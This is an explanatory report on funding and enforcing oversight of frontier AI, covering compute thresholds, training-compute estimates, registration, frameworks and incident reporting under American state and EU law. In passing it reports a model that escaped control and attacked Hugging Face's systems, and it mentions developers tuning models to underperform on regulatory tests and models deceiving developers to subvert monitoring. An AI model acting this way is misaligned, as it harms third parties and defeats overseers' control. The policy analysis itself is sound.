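# Paying for and Enforcing Oversight of Frontier AI: Thresholds, Disclosure Duties, Fees and Levies, and Whether They Last

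## What overseeing frontier AI involves and why someone must pay for it

Governments oversee frontier AI by finding out what the developers of the most capable AI models are building, judging whether those developers keep the risks under control, and stepping in when they do not. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023 the United States, several of its states, the European Union, Britain and China have written rules for such models or set up offices to test them. Carrying out the rules takes engineers, computers, lawyers and a right of entry. It also takes money, which can come from taxpayers or from the companies. That choice affects what the overseers can do and how long they can keep doing it.

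### Training runs and the companies that carry them out

Every frontier model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. During training, thousands of specialised chips repeatedly run the model on text and other data, compare its predictions with the right answers, and adjust the weights to make the next predictions slightly better. A training run is this process from start to finish. Its size is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

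Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. Undisclosed runs may be larger. A run takes months and ties up a large share of the company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months is uneconomic, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods.

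Few organisations can do this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers each used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of a standard Nvidia chip, the H100. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million), but the list is short even allowing for that uncertainty. China has large sites too, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

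OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. This helps overseers, because the cloud providers also hold records of what the AI companies are doing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists other properties that make computing power useful for oversight: it is physical and countable, suppliers can withhold it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

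### Why governments want to look before release, and after

Regulators have reason to examine a model during training, before it has hurt anyone. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training has finished, or even once the public is using it. By then a thief may have copied the weights. Governments worry most about models that could help someone build a cyber or biological weapon, but until recently they learned of a new model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them sooner. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) adds that some releases cannot be reversed, because no later penalty can withdraw a powerful model without safeguards once it is freely available. Lawmakers who cannot measure a model's danger in advance therefore use its training compute as a stand-in, and impose legal duties above a compute threshold, often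 10^26 FLOP.

Much of what a developer does also never reaches a customer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Most of the rest went into training, research and running its own model inside the company. A regulator that waits for a product to be released would therefore miss most of this activity.

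Examining models before release is not enough either. Many now work as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, and their mistakes appear in use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Members of Congress knew of the attack because OpenAI had disclosed it, and they cited it at a hearing the same week, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

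### Four duties that would make up a full regime

Belfield sorts the demands governments make of developers into four kinds and sketches how each might grow stricter as models become more dangerous. Together, the four kinds give a simple outline of a complete regime.

1. *Notify the government before a frontier training run.* This could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a "safety case", the structured argument that operators of nuclear plants must make to show that a plant is acceptably safe. At the far end lies preapproval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some biological experiments.
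2. *Describe the security around the run and the weights.* The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection. In 2024 no company met the third, the level at which a developer could probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. A stricter rule would prescribe a level instead of asking for a description.
3. *Report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs.* The purpose is to catch a run that nobody declared. Later on, auditors could receive anonymised usage reports. One proposal has them send cryptographic challenges to chips picked at random; a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use and nothing about what it is computing.
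4. *Share the results of safety tests.* At first the company runs the tests. Independent bodies could then run their own, and a regulator could eventually hold back a release until the results were good enough.

A developer's notification is self-reported, but it can be checked against reports from data centres. Belfield also proposes barring companies that refuse oversight from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier run, as an incentive to comply that doesn't require a fine.

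The scheme assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that the most capable models will continue to need the most computing power. If better algorithms let a small firm match a large one, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many scattered sites, the first and third duties would leave much uncovered. The American version rested largely on a federal executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and state laws have since replaced only parts of it.

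Belfield expects compliance to cost companies a small fraction of what they spend on development. That seems right for paperwork but less certain for preapproval, where a delay of several weeks would leave many expensive chips idle.

### What the government's side of the work requires

An office that enforces duties on AI developers must first identify which developers are covered. This takes few people, but they must know how to estimate training compute and need access to cloud providers' records and company accounts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement where the developer notifies the government and the cloud provider confirms the notification before making the chips available. The list of covered developers will grow if the threshold stays where it is. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 such models by the start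 of 2027.

Receiving reports takes little computing power but a lot of judgement. Someone has to read a developer's account of its own risks, notice what is missing, and keep the account secret from thieves and competitors. The UN board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks, so collecting documents is only part of an oversight office's job, and the easier part.

Testing is the expensive part of oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body inside the science ministry, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It also sees leading models before their release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By May 2026 it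 had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, because if a model refuses to answer a question about pathogens, testers can't tell whether it knows the answer. Some of the work must also be done on classified premises.

Agents make testing harder. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that the older method would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, while a serious error may lie in the steps it took to book it (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*, 2026). A person or another program has to review those steps.

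Investigating an incident requires the same expertise at short notice, along with the company's logs and the chance to question its employees. Whistleblowers with legal protection can report some of what inspectors would otherwise have to find. Enforcement requires lawyers and a statute. CAISI cannot compel developers to act and has little influence within its own government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. CAISI had apparently tested Mythos only days before, and its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. The British institute also has no direct regulatory powers, although Transformer considers it more influential in government.

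All five tasks draw on the same small pool of people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House hearing in July that the experts who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses METR as a yardstick for staffing, a private evaluator that employs 30 people and concentrates almost entirely on the risks of agents. The European Commission unit that enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models has a much wider remit, and one proposal would bring its staff to 100.

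Frontier AI developers have far more money than the public bodies that test their models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million in under two hours, and of the British institute's budget in less than a day. Public testers have to compete with the salaries that companies this well funded can offer. The comparison doesn't show how much oversight should cost, because a tester doesn't need a developer's resources.

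### Duties and promises

Developers now do some things for overseers because the law requires them and others because they promised to. A company can drop a promise it no longer finds worth keeping, but a legal duty still binds it, and an authority can penalise a breach. The Hindustan Times reported that in an accord with the White House in autumn 2026, AI companies promised to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. California, by contrast, has legally required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

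Voluntary and statutory oversight differ less in practice than on paper. CAISI has tested dozens of models under voluntary agreements. But the force of a statutory duty depends a good deal on its budget, and a duty that no official has time to check is close to a voluntary promise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records public comments from some respondents who feared that, with the state's present capacity, new guardrails would be ineffective or even harmful.

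### Four sources of money

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency from general revenue, usually for one year. An agency funded this way is not beholden to the companies it oversees. But the legislature must keep renewing the grant, and Faivre and Cen observe that this makes the funding depend on political priorities, which can shift.

A supervisory fee is a charge on regulated companies that recovers the cost of overseeing them. American tobacco companies pay such fees towards their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, and New York's frontier AI law includes one, called an assessment. The companies pay more if oversight costs more.

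A compute levy is a tax based on how much computing power a company uses, regardless of what it costs to oversee that company. It could raise far more than a regulator needs, or less. The proceeds go into the general budget unless the law earmarks them for a specific purpose, so a levy on AI does not by itself fund oversight.

The last source of funding is gifts from AI companies. The UK government says OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research programme of the AI Security Institute. Companies also give in kind when they lend testers unreleased models. Gifts can arrive quickly, need no legislation, and suit research well enough. They are a poor basis for enforcement because the giver can stop giving and may be the next company under investigation.

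### The concentrated-cost problem

Political sustainability is the capacity of a policy to stay in force and effective after governments, interests and public attention change. Oversight of frontier AI is at a disadvantage because its main burdens fall on a few companies, while its benefits are spread thinly across everyone. Suppose it cost $100 million a year, roughly what Representative Jay Obernolte told the hearing CAISI would eventually need. That is about 30 cents per American, too little for anyone to lobby over. Divided among five developers, it is $20 million each, which is enough to notice, though a delayed launch, secrets in the hands of officials, and a regulator who may say no are larger burdens for them. Five companies can also easily agree on a position and hire people to argue it. The benefit consists mostly of accidents that do not happen, which no voter can see and no agency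 can prove it prevented, and much of it goes to people not yet born. Faivre and Cen describe the same imbalance in terms of risk, with private firms capturing the gains of frontier development while society at large bears the small chance of a catastrophe. An incident can reverse the balance for a time, because it makes the harm visible and gives legislators a reason to act, but the companies will still be lobbying after public attention has moved on.

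## Deciding who is covered: compute, revenue and spending thresholds

Which companies are covered depends mainly on the law's compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The developer of a model between the two thresholds must test it, reduce its risks, report incidents and secure its weights under the EU law, but has no duties under the two state laws. Above 10^26 FLOP, the states reserve most of the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

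### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition ("parameters" is another word for the model's weights). Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, adds these up to six operations per parameter per token:

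C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model reads during training, counting repeats. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is well above the EU's line and a little over a third of the way to the American one. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25.

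Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, so N counts only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need only 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice, typically 30 to 50%. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 40% of full speed, 20,000 of these chips would take about 24 weeks to complete the run above. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) cover both methods in an annex.

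A developer has all these figures, but outsiders often have to estimate them. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even the estimates it labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would mean a range of 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, which is entirely above the EU's threshold but falls on both sides of the states' threshold.

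### What counts towards the total

The formula describes pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which trains it on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "material modifications", and California's definition has the same wording.

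To reach 10^26 FLOP, the model in the example would need another 6.4 × 10^25. Generating a token during reinforcement learning takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the model were trained once on every token it generated, it would reach the threshold after about 20 trillion tokens, more than were used in its pre-training. A model that had already used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training would need only another 2 × 10^25, a quarter of its pre-training compute.

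In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning then usually added about 1% and downstream developers would have had to recalculate the total for every variant they made. The first reason is now weaker, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has become more important relative to pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state definitions do not mention.

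Both state laws mostly address the worry about downstream developers. They base coverage on the computing power a company has itself used or intends to use, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not seem to become a frontier developer.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is better than any alternative for the first step, picking out the few models that deserve a closer look. They do not claim that it measures danger. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (the size of its prediction errors), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. Each of these links is loose, so compute is a very crude guide to risk.

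Part of the reason is that companies know roughly how much compute a large training run will take before it starts, because the chips are so expensive that they plan these runs carefully. A law can therefore require good security while the model is still being trained.

Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps universities and small firms out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations costs $7 million and for one of 10^26 operations $70 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, computing performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices have followed, the same runs would now cost less than half as much.

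Their third reason is that outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. A cloud provider can count the hours its chips ran without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the EU's and the American rules, among others, and found that they still rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them.

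If compute is only a filter, the requirements that a compute threshold triggers should be light or reversible. Heim and Koessler would have it trigger notification, testing and some precautions, and would use the test results to decide which safeguards stay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise advises against using compute alone.

The EU's law comes fairly close to this design. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model is not among the most capable. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer carries the burden of proof and that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. METR (2026) points out that the European AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The state definitions rely on the numbers and allow no such discretion, which makes coverage easier to predict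 but harder to correct when the thresholds cover the wrong company.

### How a capable model could stay under the line

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and a much smaller company could build it without any obligations to either state. Heim and Koessler argue that this is gradual progress rather than a loophole, because with the algorithms available at any given time, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Their argument is a good response to concerns about evasion, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants the threshold to mark a fixed level of danger.

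Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, is harder to deal with. The small model gets much of the benefit of the large model's training without repeating it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation among the techniques that undermine the EU's threshold. How much it does so depends on which compute is counted. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model. Its own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text takes another 8 × 10^24, for a total just under the EU's threshold. Including the large model's own training would raise the total to 4.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. If another company owns the large model, the developer of the small one may not know how much compute to add.

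*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) raises the broader objection that capability increasingly comes from computation at the time of use. A finished model can reason at greater length, attempt a problem many times, or work in a loop with software tools and a memory, none of which adds to training compute. In Ansari's illustration, which uses hypothetical rather than measured figures, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers. Epoch AI does not try to infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores, because the model does so much of its work when answering. Ansari finds that the EU's Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code all leave out computation at the time of use. The definitions in California and New York also leave it out.

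A threshold for use, however, would be hard to write. Producing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so the 400-billion-parameter model will have used as much computation in service as in training once it has written 45 trillion tokens for customers. A limit on total use would pick out popular models, whether or not they were dangerous. A limit on the computation behind a single request would require monitoring what customers do, which Ansari warns raises sharper privacy problems than monitoring training runs. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add monitoring and controls at the point of use. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of the 20 mechanisms that *Beyond Training* reviews, but none of the 20 would be adequate against a state that runs a model itself and wants to hide what it is doing.

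The objection is strongest for models some way below the thresholds. The companies that can afford the most computing power for running their models are mostly those with the biggest training runs, which the thresholds already cover.

A developer might also try splitting a training run. Splitting it into stages fails under the state laws, which add later training to the original run. Spreading it over many sites doesn't change the total either, so the duty remains, but the authorities may never learn of the run. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds depend on two conditions. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. Training across scattered sites weakens the first condition. Better algorithms, distillation and computation at the time of use weaken the second, which is harder to fix because more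 inspection would not extend the law to models below the threshold.

### How many models and companies exceed the lines

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers, and could not rule out that another 22 had reached that level. The developers include the large American companies, Mistral in France, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China, and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only two models had estimates above 10^26: Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Several others had no numerical estimate.

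Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The count excludes unannounced models and treats a base model and its refined versions as one, so an office that counted each version separately would have a longer list.

The number of companies is smaller and grows more slowly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the California law covers about five to eight companies. It also states that no existing model has reached 10^26 FLOP, which appears to conflict with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4. Good figures for the newest models are scarce. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with about 10^27 FLOP, and reports no reliable estimate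 to compare it with.

For the largest developers, a training run of 10^26 operations is no longer exceptional. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could carry out 10^26 operations in under two days. No company would use all its chips for one training run, but the threshold now separates the leading developers from everyone else and is of little use for identifying which of their models are unusual.

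### Revenue, spending and capability tests

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test to the state's bill, SB 53, to protect startups. The committee set the minimum at $100 million a year, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the test applies to the gross revenue of the company and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year. Accountants already calculate that figure, so the test avoids disputes about computing hardware.

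Revenue alone is a poor guide to danger. A revenue threshold would cover Saudi Aramco, whose one model on Epoch AI's list is among the smallest, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Adding the 10^26 compute threshold excludes Aramco. But the two tests together miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing. It could train a model as large as OpenAI's and owe only the lighter duties. A fast-growing company also avoids the heavier duties for some months, because the test uses the previous year's revenue. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the law, which states that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. New York adds an exemption for accredited colleges and universities in the state doing academic research.

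A test of development spending would cover a laboratory that has no customers, because it still has to pay for chips. It would also cover a company that spread a large budget over many models, each just below the compute threshold. New York first passed a test based on the cost of computing and then replaced it with California's revenue test. Spending is harder to define than revenue. A legislature would have to decide whether salaries, data and failed experiments count, and how to price computing when a company owns its chips, as Google does. Unless it were limited to general-purpose models, the test would cover a company that spends heavily on self-driving cars. And because the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling, a fixed dollar threshold would exempt larger training runs every year.

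Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts as frontier any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That would include distilled models and models that reason for a long time, and nobody would have to amend the definition as the field advances. But a model would no longer be covered once it fell more than a year behind, even though it would be as dangerous as on the day it was released.

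The larger difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler add that testers can rarely prove a capability is absent, that small changes in the wording of a question can alter the score, and that a developer can choose flattering tests or build a model to do badly on the ones that trigger regulation. They would therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. They advise regulators against using "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

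Specialised models need separate treatment because biology tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a general threshold misses nearly all of them. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California and New York have no equivalent, and their definitions cover only models designed for general use. The EU also has a 10^23 threshold, but it serves a different purpose. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* (2025) describes it as an indication that a model that generates text, images or video is general-purpose.

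### Keeping a threshold up to date

Training compute at the frontier is growing about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold soon falls well below it. Regulators can raise the threshold to keep up, and Belfield describes the 10^26 threshold as meant to rise so that it affects only a few systems. However, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can now reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler give other reasons to move the threshold. It could rise if regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless or if society gets better at defending itself, and it could fall if attackers become more numerous or more capable.

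Legislators have to choose whether to tie the threshold to a fixed level of capability or to the leading companies. A threshold tied to fixed capability must fall over time, and the number of covered companies will grow until a small office cannot keep up. If the threshold instead follows the leading companies, it must rise, and the law will stop covering models that seemed dangerous enough to regulate two years earlier. Erben and colleagues prefer the second approach and suggest aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This suits an office with few staff and limits the number of companies with a reason to lobby against the law. It also leaves the dangers of models that are no longer covered to other laws. In New York, the choice affects the budget too, because the large frontier developers share the cost of the office that oversees them.

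The EU's compute threshold is fairly easy to change, because the Commission can amend it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler object to the mention of hardware because cheaper computing lets more companies reach the threshold but does not make a model at the threshold any more dangerous.

In the American states, the legislature decides whether to change the definitions. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. New York's office will include any recommended changes in a yearly report from 2028. An earlier version of the California bill would have let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation,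 but lawmakers removed that power, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Heim and Koessler thought regulators should reconsider a threshold at least every couple of months. If a yearly recommendation takes another year to become law, the largest training runs will have grown about 25-fold in the meantime.

A formula could avoid the delay. Heim and Koessler mention one that would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. With Grok 4 as the largest known run, that would be 5 × 10^25 today; if Greenblatt is right about Mythos, it would be 10^26. The threshold would therefore depend on a number that companies keep secret, and a developer planning a run could not be sure whether it would be above the threshold by the time the run ended.

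## What developers must publish and report

Developers above these thresholds must publish some documents and give others only to the authorities. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three laws share much of their wording. The EU's AI Act places comparable duties on developers of models with systemic risk, and a Code of Practice published in 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Signing the Code is optional, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in some other way.

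### Registration

From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until the new year to register. WRFA, a local radio station, reported that Marc Gilman was appointed as the office's first full-time employee, that more will follow, and that other department staff are already working on the law.

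The statement contains the company's names and addresses, three contacts for officials, and its main owners. Under the New York State Senate's text, a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so it will usually have no owners to list. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes, and pays a share of the office's costs. DIGIT publishes the list of registered companies without the contact details, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

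Illinois will also require registration from January 2027, with yearly renewal. California has no such requirement. The EU requires notice about individual models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be while the model is still in training. An American registration identifies the company and its owners but, unless DIGIT asks for more, doesn't alert regulators to a coming training run. The state laws therefore have no real counterpart to the first of Belfield's four duties, notice before a frontier run.

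### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework explains how the company looks for catastrophic risk and what it does about any it finds. The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

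New York's law lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover. The company must explain which capabilities would indicate that a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies to such a model, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, its internal governance, the risks of using its own models, the technical standards it follows, and when it will revise the framework.

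The law lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. A developer could set its danger threshold high, promise modest safeguards above it, and still comply. But it must keep the commitments it publishes, because New York's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This is the most forceful part of the disclosure rules, though it also gives company lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording.

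The statutes differ a little in how vague they let developers be. An early draft of California's SB 53 required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The enacted version requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic, and Illinois uses the same verb. New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, treats the California and New York frameworks as identical, and a company will probably publish one document for both. Still, New York officials have better statutory text to cite if they want to challenge a vague framework.

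Developers must review the framework every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No authority has to approve the change. Read literally, the rule would let a company relax a safeguard, release a model and publish its justification up to 30 days later.

The Paypers reported that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and review companies' frameworks with DIGIT, the New York office. The Act does not require DIGIT's approval before publication, but the office can write rules that require further reports or disclosures.

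New York and Illinois let developers redact any published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. No one checks redactions before publication, but the developer must keep the full version for five years, since it could be needed in a later investigation. In Illinois, the independent auditor will also have access to the full version.

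Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice give an unredacted copy of their framework to the European AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. They publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. As a result, the AI Office routinely sees more than American regulators do, though the public in Europe may see less than the public in California.

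### The transparency report at release

Every frontier developer in the three states must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version need only include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

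Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators for a particular release, so a developer could truthfully report that none took part. A system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the required information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed law, also requires the summaries in machine-readable form, which would make companies' claims easier to compare.

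Developers may publish the report on the day of release, which leaves the authorities and the public no time to object before customers start using the model. The duty applies only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Giving an outside tester access does not count as deployment, and a model used only within the company needs no transparency report.

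In Europe, developers that follow the Code send the AI Office a longer model report explaining why they consider the model's remaining risks acceptable. They normally send it by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the content used for training. SB 53 has no such requirement, but a separate Californian law, AB 2013, makes developers disclose details of their training data (CalMatters, 2025).

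### Regular summaries of risk from internal use

A company may run its most capable model internally for months before customers see it. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, DIGIT in New York, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency.

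*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that developers in California can specify a different schedule themselves. In New York they can only request one, and DIGIT has to agree. If it hasn't, the summary is due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to guidance described by the National Law Review, so the summary for January to March would be due by the end of April.

These summaries are confidential and exempt from the states' public-records laws. New York limits access to authorised staff, though DIGIT may share the summaries with other government bodies. A developer's right to redact applies only to documents it publishes, so in principle the state can receive information in these summaries that the company would remove from a public document.

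Developers must summarise "any" assessments of internal risk each quarter, but the law sets no minimum number of assessments and doesn't specify what tests they must include. It requires only that the framework describe how the company assesses these risks. A developer that studies the risks closely will therefore have more to report than one that rarely looks, which gives developers an incentive to look less, even though this is the only regular filing that covers models before release.

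### Incident reports and their deadlines

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident, although New York penalises only large developers for failing to. The RAISE Act recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
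3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke does not count.

Illinois uses the same list, and California's definition has the same scope, according to the summary in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The theft of a frontier model's weights becomes reportable only when somebody is hurt, even though all the security rules exist to protect those weights.

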